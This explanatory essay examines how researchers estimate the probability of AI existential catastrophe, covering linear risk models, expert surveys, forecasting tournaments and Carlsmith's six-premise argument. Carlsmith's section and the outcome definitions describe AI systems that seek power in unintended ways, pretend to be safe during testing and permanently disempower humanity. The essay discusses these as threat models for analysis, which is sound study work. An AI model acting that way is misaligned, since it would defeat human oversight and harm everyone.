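# Linear Risk Models and Deep Uncertainty in Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe

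## Risk, uncertainty and the meaning of a probability of catastrophe

Researchers, forecasters and AI developers have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom). An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. Estimates differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on a 2023 exercise involving 22 people with opposed views. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%.

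Many estimates use a linear risk model, in which the estimator breaks the route to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to estimate a probability of about 5% by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) instead listed four ways humanity might survive and asked how likely it is that all four fail. Critics object that the steps affect one another, that the list may be incomplete, and that a single number hides how little anyone knows. Carlsmith replies that people who care about the future already bet on it through their actions, whether or not they write down the odds.

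### Two meanings of probability

A probability can be a long-run frequency. A fair die lands on six in about one sixth of a long series of rolls, and an insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting fires. A probability can also be a degree of belief, or credence, which is how strongly a person expects something on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone whose credence in an event is 10% should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Frequencies and credences follow the same arithmetic rules.

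Linear models depend on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose that in 100 warehouse fires the alarm fails 10 times, and that in 5 of those 10 fires the sprinklers also fail, because both systems share a power supply. The probability of sprinkler failure given alarm failure, written P(S | A), is 5/10, or 50%. The probability that both fail is P(A) × P(S | A) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. If the sprinklers fail in 8 of the 100 fires overall, an analyst who used 8% instead of 50% would get 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8%, about a sixth of the right answer.

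An estimator can find a frequency for the warehouses by counting, but not for an AI existential catastrophe, which has never happened and, in the case of extinction, can happen only once. Its probability can therefore only be a degree of belief. An estimator may still borrow a frequency from some wider class of events, but then has to choose the class. In the Forecasting Research Institute exercise, the worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans came. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Both groups can cite a historical record, but choosing which record applies to AI is a matter of judgement, so the resulting probability is still a degree of belief.

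A credence is not arbitrary, because it has to be consistent with a person's other credences and should change when new evidence comes in. But no run of trials will show that 5% was right and 10% wrong. Carlsmith calls his own estimate highly unstable and subjective, and says that he cares less about the number than about setting out the argument so that others can dispute it.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

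*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on the survival-stories model, traces economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight in 1921 and John Maynard Keynes in 1937. Under risk, the odds are known but the outcome is not certain, as in roulette, while under uncertainty the odds are unknown, either because nobody can find them out or because they are undefined. Grossi finds the distinction philosophically dubious, since uncertainty is surely a kind of risk, but keeps it because it identifies dangers that do not appear in a model's figures.

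A rival tradition holds that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to a rational person. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that we can infer a person's probabilities from the bets they prefer. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they assigned a definite probability to every event and maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. On this view, a person has a probability even for an unprecedented catastrophe and needs only to think hard enough to find it. Much of the argument over P(doom) is about whether this view is correct.

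Risk analysts make a related distinction between sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates both with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The uncertainty about which face will land upwards is aleatoric, because no amount of study will settle it before the roll. The observer is also uncertain about what the three unseen faces look like, but this uncertainty is epistemic and could be resolved by turning the die over.

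The observer can still give a single probability of rolling a star, but only by making an assumption about the hidden faces. If the visible faces are typical, each hidden face has a one-in-three chance of bearing a star, and the answer is 1/3. If star and blank are equally likely on each hidden face, the expected number of stars is 2.5 and the answer is 2.5/6, or about 42%. The real proportion of starred faces could be anything from one in six to four in six. Either estimate is good enough for someone who has to place one bet now, which is a fair point in favour of point estimates. But someone deciding whether to pay to see the hidden faces also needs to know how much the real proportion could vary, which neither estimate shows.

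Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from lack of knowledge rather than chance variation. Intrusions into computer networks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so methods suited to chance variation often work there. Existential risk from AI has no such history. Experiments help less than their precise results suggest. A study may find that AI models advocate using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but that frequency applies only to the simulation. Nobody knows how real crises will unfold or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice in one. Lohn concludes that probability alone is a poor tool for assessing this risk. A follower of Savage would answer that ignorance justifies a cautious credence and further research, but does not justify having no credence at all.

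### Ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The best-known challenge to Savage came from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People can bet $100 on red or on black, and most choose red, which they know has a one in three chance. When the same people can then bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", which they know has a two in three chance.

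Each choice looks sensible, but no set of probabilities fits both. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the reverse, since yellow appears in both options. Ellsberg put such choices to leading theorists. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's rules. Others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their answers after reflection. Ellsberg claimed that careful people can decline to act on any single probability without being confused. He did not think everyone should avoid the unknown mixture, and he considered the minority who preferred it no less reasonable.

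The urn is the standard example of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what probability to give an outcome one has already identified. It is a mild form of uncertainty, because the person knows the three colours, the number of balls and the prize. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes. The urn would come closer to that if nobody knew what colours it held, or whether the ball would come from that urn at all. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, links deep uncertainty to Keynes's 1921 work and adds that several such uncertainties can compound one another, and that some may be impossible to resolve.

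Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe involve both ambiguity and deep uncertainty. A forecaster who has a clear picture of AI systems seizing power, but cannot choose between 2% and 20% as its probability, faces ambiguity. Two forecasters face deep uncertainty if they disagree about whether catastrophe would come through such a seizure, through war or through people gradually handing decisions over to machines. Averaging their percentages would not resolve that disagreement.

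### What "linear" means

The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason set out in 1997, comes from the study of accidents. Each slice of cheese is a protective barrier, and each hole is a way for that barrier to fail. An accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. In Grossi's example of Covid, governments could close borders and isolate arrivals, households could keep a sick member apart, and individuals could wash their hands and wear masks. Together these measures give strong protection partly because they work separately, since closing a border doesn't affect how often people wash their hands. Cappelen and colleagues apply the model to AI, treating each of their survival stories as a slice.

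Grossi calls such models linear because each barrier acts on its own, the holes are independent of each other, and the path to the accident runs through the layers in a fixed order. This is unrelated to mathematical linearity, where an output changes in proportion to its inputs. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of threats. Halving one layer's failure rate halves that total, and halving all three reduces it to an eighth, or 0.0125%. Modest disagreements about each layer's failure rate can therefore become a very large disagreement about the total.

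Multiplying the probabilities also does not assume that the layers are independent. As the warehouse example showed, the product is correct for connected failures as long as each probability is conditional on the failures before it. Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each layer is to succeed if the previous layers have failed. The criticism is that people who picture separate slices in a row may well estimate each one as if the others did not affect it. Grossi, drawing on safety research, replies that in complex systems the holes move over time and accidents often arise from unexpected interactions between parts, so safety is a property of the whole system.

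### The event and the date

Two people who both put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10% may be estimating different events. Carlsmith adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, but so might a future in which people survive but have no say in it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity can recover. They call a disaster that strikes about a tenth of the world's population catastrophic, and consider it existential only if humanity can never regain its full potential.

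Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Extinction means that no human life remains, and near-extinction means that the population falls drastically for thousands of years. Loss of autonomy means that AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. Loss of control is milder, since AI systems govern but may leave people considerable freedom in private life. Cappelen and colleagues count all of these except loss of control as existential, and note that a stricter definition of doom will give a lower probability.

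The meaning of "loss of control" varies especially widely. One scheme uses it for the mildest of four outcomes, while *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain, notably human extinction, and uses "bounded" loss of control for less absolute cases.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of failure modes, treats existential catastrophe as any of three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it. Evidence for one endpoint is not automatically evidence for another. Someone who argues that AI could cause extinction, for instance, has to explain why no scattered group would survive,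 whereas someone who argues that it could cause permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could never reverse it.

The endpoints can also overlap, which affects their combined probability. Suppose someone assigns 2% to extinction, 3% to irreversible collapse and 6% to permanent loss of human influence. The probability of at least one of them is 11% if they never occur together, and 6% if the two rarer outcomes always come with the third. If the three are independent, an assumption Sienicki and Sienicki decline to make, it is about 10.6% (1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.94).

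| Work | What counts | What falls outside | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AI systems that seek power in unintended ways permanently disempower nearly everyone, and this destroys humanity's potential | Catastrophe from AI by any other route | To 2070 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Extinction, or a world economy under $1 trillion a year or a population under 1 million, for at least a million years | AI rule over a large population with a working economy | Beginning by 2100 |
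| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy | Loss of political control alone | A few thousand years |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment | Disasters from which humanity can recover | Whatever period the assessor states |

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on whether to include a future in which AI systems govern for ever while billions of people live comfortable private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would include it if people had permanently lost their influence over civilisation's course. Cappelen and colleagues would not, and it also falls outside the institute's definition. Carlsmith treats whether disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe as a separate question, in his sixth premise.

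The deadline matters as much. The headline of a September 2026 CBS News report, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives an event but no deadline. Suppose that a figure of 10% covers the next ten years, with a constant yearly chance of about 1.05%. The probability would then be about 37% by 2070, 54% by 2100 and nearly 100% within a thousand years. The constant yearly chance is only an illustration, because the danger might instead peak while the first very powerful systems arrive and then pass. Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

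The size of a disagreement about AI risk can depend on which outcomes and period forecasters are asked about. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute exercise, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, while the worried group's was 20%, more than 160 times as high. The organisers also asked about a broader set of outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Because both the outcomes and the period changed, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the smaller gap. But timing must account for much of it. The worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force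 shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

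## Asking experts and forecasters for a number

The quickest way to get a probability of AI catastrophe is to ask people who have thought about it, which risk analysts call elicitation. This doesn't require a model of how the catastrophe would happen, because respondents can reason however they like. Most figures in public debate come from elicitation.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The radio station Gaydio reported that he called the risk from present models low but feared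 a "superintelligence" arising as AI systems build smarter versions of themselves.

Other people soon combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated the forecast as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, and The Irish Times used the same date in its headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and if the yearly chance were constant, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4.4% by the end of 2030.

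Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of disaster from an aircraft maker's head of safety. The outsiders are reading the number correctly, because someone with a credence of 10% is committed to the same bets whether a great deal of evidence supports it or almost none. But they can't tell from the number alone how much evidence supports it.

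Other prominent estimates vary just as much. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives 10% to 20% and says anyone who offers such a figure is reporting a gut feeling.

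In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that a probability from an "alignment science lead" implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Epidemiologists could compare Covid with earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. His objection applies equally to low figures, since someone who says 0.1% has not observed the event either. Marcus (2026) disputed the forecast itself in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, telling readers they need not worry about extinction by 2030.

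In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made pundits accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method doesn't work for a prediction that everyone will die. Harford adds that even an accurate number may not help. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

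Harford also describes a partial solution to the waiting problem, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock is involved. In this project, AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths. The smaller disasters may happen often enough to check the forecasts. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth, so these forecasts contradict Hubinger's, even though they concern different events.

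In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that he does not know how worried to be, but he calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This figure is correct only if he means 0.1 percentage points, since cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. His calculation therefore depends on how much a research programme would change the risk rather than on the total risk, and that change is no easier to estimate.

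### What the surveys and tournaments found

Asking many people in a uniform way makes the results depend less on who happens to post on X. The most elaborate attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. They worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast well and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

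The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more. That 48-fold spread across the middle half of the experts is much larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians.

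The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with the smaller exercise, in which the opening medians were 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants. Lohn cites this 250-fold gap as a sign of how little agreement there is, and later reinterprets the two figures as possible mixtures of evidence and ignorance. But the institute chose the participants for their opposed views, so the gap does not measure how much experts disagree in general. The institute also describes the worried participants as all domain experts and the sceptics as mainly superforecasters, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of expertise in AI from the effect of skill in forecasting.

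Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That wording sets no deadline and gives extinction only as an example. In a later survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, the research group AI Impacts put differently worded questions to different respondents. *Expert Opinion*, an online review of such surveys, reports that the mean answers ranged from 9% for the "extremely bad" wording to 19.4% for a question about humans failing to control AI systems and suffering extinction or similarly severe disempowerment as a result. Some of that difference is legitimate, since disempowerment is a wider category than extinction. But the question about control also names a cause,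 and people tend to find an outcome more likely once they can picture how it would come about.

Whether a report gives the mean or the median also matters. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 39%. The median is 5% and the mean is 10%. Raising the highest answer to 84% would increase the mean to 15% without changing the median.

Experts' answers also vary with their familiarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts. Many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those least familiar with these ideas were the least concerned. This result fits equally well whether understanding the arguments makes people worry, as safety researchers may conclude, or people who already worry are more likely to read them.

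Some of the highest survey figures cover the shortest period. Scribner reports that experts surveyed by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons. Those figures are several times the 3% chance of extinction by 2100 that the tournament experts gave. The estimates are compatible because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, but a newspaper could report both as "the chance of AI catastrophe".

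By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall on these questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

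Because of the overall tie, greater forecasting skill among superforecasters is no longer a reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. The mathematics result counts a little against the lower figure, because anyone who expects powerful AI to arrive late has less of the century left in which it could cause a catastrophe. But a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep control of it, and the benchmark questions don't test forecasts about control.

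### What could justify an estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these numbers has an adequate basis. They consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement.

Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, which is a group of similar past cases. For car insurance, the choice of class might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

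When there is a good theory, deduction can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts. They can work out how frequency falls with size, extrapolate to larger impacts than anyone has observed, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI. Some estimate when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but even if that assumption is right, they can't derive from it the probability that people lose control of AI.

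That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers. They argue that a forecaster's intuition still has to come from past cases or from some theory, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from saying which. They read tournament participants' written reasons and found the same speculation that ordinary people engage in, such as the idea that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run.

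The argument is strong against anyone who defends 3% over 1%. It is a weaker reason to ignore the estimates altogether, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that reference classes differ only in degree and that they do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. Even a poor reference class rules out some answers. Few people would accept 99.99% or one in a billion without a very good reason, and that reaction is itself a rough judgement of probability.

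Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high P(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They suspect, too, that the forecasting community attracts people who worry about existential risk. That last suspicion fits poorly with the tournament results, since the skilled forecasters gave much lower figures than the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside biases that would make the estimates too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. But that principle concerns what governments may do and gives no reason to believe that the true risk is low.

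### Why track records do not settle it

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate may still point to a good record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 0.3% scores 0.003², or 0.000009, and one who said 3% scores 0.03², or 0.0009, a difference of 0.00089. If two forecasters give 60% and 70% to an ordinary event that then happens, they score 0.16 and 0.09. That difference of 0.07 is nearly 80 times as large, so one ordinary question can affect forecasters' relative records more than their disagreement about extinction does.

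The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters a little better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If there is no catastrophe, they score 0.003 and 0.030. If there is one, they score 5.8 and 3.5, which is a large difference, but nobody could record it after an extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor generalize the point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she greatly overstates very rare risks. The two forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of a better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion for a better average Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate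 of rare risks from forecasters' track records.

The conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers come from scoring all the forecasts together. An examiner could look only at the occasions when the second forecaster said 1%. If she is right, about 20 events should happen in 2,000 such cases, but only about 10 would. Putting the same questions to both forecasters also helps. Suppose one person says 0.3% and another says 3% to each of 100 unrelated questions, and the true chance is always 0.3%. The person who said 3% gets the better Brier score only if at least two of the events happen, which has about a 4% chance.

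An examiner can check forecasts of rare events if there are enough of them, but it is hard to find a hundred rare events that resemble AI extinction closely enough for skill at predicting them to count as evidence of skill at predicting extinction. The reference class problem therefore applies to forecasters as well as to events. Smaller AI disasters are the most promising candidates, though someone could perfectly judge the frequency of accidents that kill a thousand people and still know little about a system that escapes control altogether.

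The tournament's organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so that they didn't have to wait decades to score them. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. The method relies on the assumption that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and so to each other. Where there is little evidence to find, participants may score better by staying close to a published median, and forecasts in later tournaments could then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

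### Declining to give a number

Defenders of point estimates reply that a person who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on risk assessment in public life, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers must rely on rough probabilities drawn from experts' judgements.

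Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected benefit is 500 times the probability of catastrophe, so the rule is worth adopting if that probability is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures and still rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower, and leaving that implicit estimate unstated makes it harder to challenge.

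But the decision shows only whether the government's estimate is above or below 0.2%. Forecasters who say 0.3% and 3% would both adopt the rule. They would choose differently only if it cost more, say 10 units, which would raise the threshold to 2%. A government might also reject the rule because it doubts that the rule would halve the risk, in which case its choice doesn't reveal its P(doom). And if people choose the way Ellsberg's subjects did, they have no single probability for an observer to infer.

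*Big bang, low bar* also considers "Pascal's mugging", the objection that if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply relies on the estimates whose basis is in dispute, so it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. A decision-maker may need a number, but that does not give the available estimates a better basis.

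Gold's proposal to warn without numbers leaves listeners to guess how large the risk is. Giving a number does not fully solve this problem. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. But her number let listeners see that they disagreed with her, which they could not have done if she had only called the risk "serious".

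### Elicitation compared with other methods

Asking experts and forecasters is one of several ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, informally rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. About 45% of their 66 sources, including every one that discussed AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion.

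| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
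| Adapting a large existing model | High | High | Very low | High |

A fault tree works backwards from a failure through the combinations of faults that could produce it. A Bayesian network does the same but can represent faults that influence each other. Few hazards have large models like those for climate. Researchers on nuclear war have more to work with than those on AI. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) reports that they have used fault trees, records of close calls and data on false alarms from warning systems.

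Researchers who use the same model can still disagree widely. Beard and colleagues describe two sets of researchers who estimated the risk that experiments with modified influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection combines with a failure of containment, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, far more than the tournament's medians did. Readers could at least use the model to see which inputs caused the difference, which they can't do with a bare P(doom).

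Beard and colleagues recommend structured elicitation for AI, in particular the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers a set of questions and a facilitator circulates the answers and reasons anonymously. People with extreme views justify them, and everyone then revises their answers. Careful questioning can also uncover views that a survey would miss. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea as impossible. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and then what properties such a disease would need. Afterward, only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health authorities would always stop it in time.

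The tournament came two years later and included much of what Beard and colleagues had asked for, such as repeated rounds, written reasons and incentives. It documented the disagreement better, but participants moved little towards consensus. Supporters of structured methods would also weight the experts' answers. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024), a paper about ice sheets and sea-level rise, defends methods that test experts' probabilities against known answers and give more weight to those who do well. It calls "deep uncertainty" a fig leaf for a return to unstructured guessing. However, Beard and colleagues doubt that the weights would mean much for existential risk, because nobody knows how success on short-term questions relates to success on questions about unprecedented events.

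Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to Beard, Rowe and Fox in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He compared the ten methods and found that those that are easier to use tend to give worse results, so better estimates will generally take more work. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off but maintained that researchers could easily improve both ease of use and quality. In their original paper, for example, they wrote that a few hours of training teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and that stating this uncertainty takes little extra effort.

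Baum also split the probability of an existential catastrophe into the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that the event leads to the collapse of civilisation or worse. Most surveys ask only for the product of the two, so two respondents can both say 5% even if one thinks the event is likely but unlikely to lead to collapse and the other thinks the reverse.

Beard and colleagues point out that asking for the factors separately creates its own difficulty. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance of superintelligence and the chance that it would cause extinction. The first says 90% and 1%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Multiplying each expert's two estimates gives probabilities of extinction by this route of 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each factor is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%, nearly three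 times as much.

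## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe or survival

Using a linear model takes more work than answering a survey, because the estimator has to choose the steps and judge how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened.

### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability justifies multiplying the steps. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C | A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Multiplying P(A), P(B | A) and P(C | A and B) cancels everything except P(A and B and C). The rule works for any number of events in any order. The events can be unrelated or connected, as they are in the warehouse example.

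The product is the probability that every listed event happens. It equals the probability of catastrophe only if those events together always lead to catastrophe and catastrophe cannot happen without them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith published his estimate in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans and understand what power over people would let them do. Each credence below is conditional on the premises before it being true.

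| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far | Chance that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
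| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The last column shows that, apart from the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, Carlsmith expected safety to come mostly from the third premise being false. He thought AI systems' goals would be hard to control because developers select systems for measurable behaviour and do not directly set or understand their goals. But he expected testing to expose many problems before deployment, and he was unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safe.

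Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from disempowering everyone. He thought people might contain the early failures, and that frightening incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. He also listed ways this could go wrong, such as AI improving too fast for anyone to learn from the incidents.

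In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the credences can double a product of this kind. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

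Carlsmith also warned that the answer might depend on the number of premises. People hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 4.6%. The shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high as the original 5.1%. The discrepancy is negligible compared with his uncertainty. But he acknowledged that the check is weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

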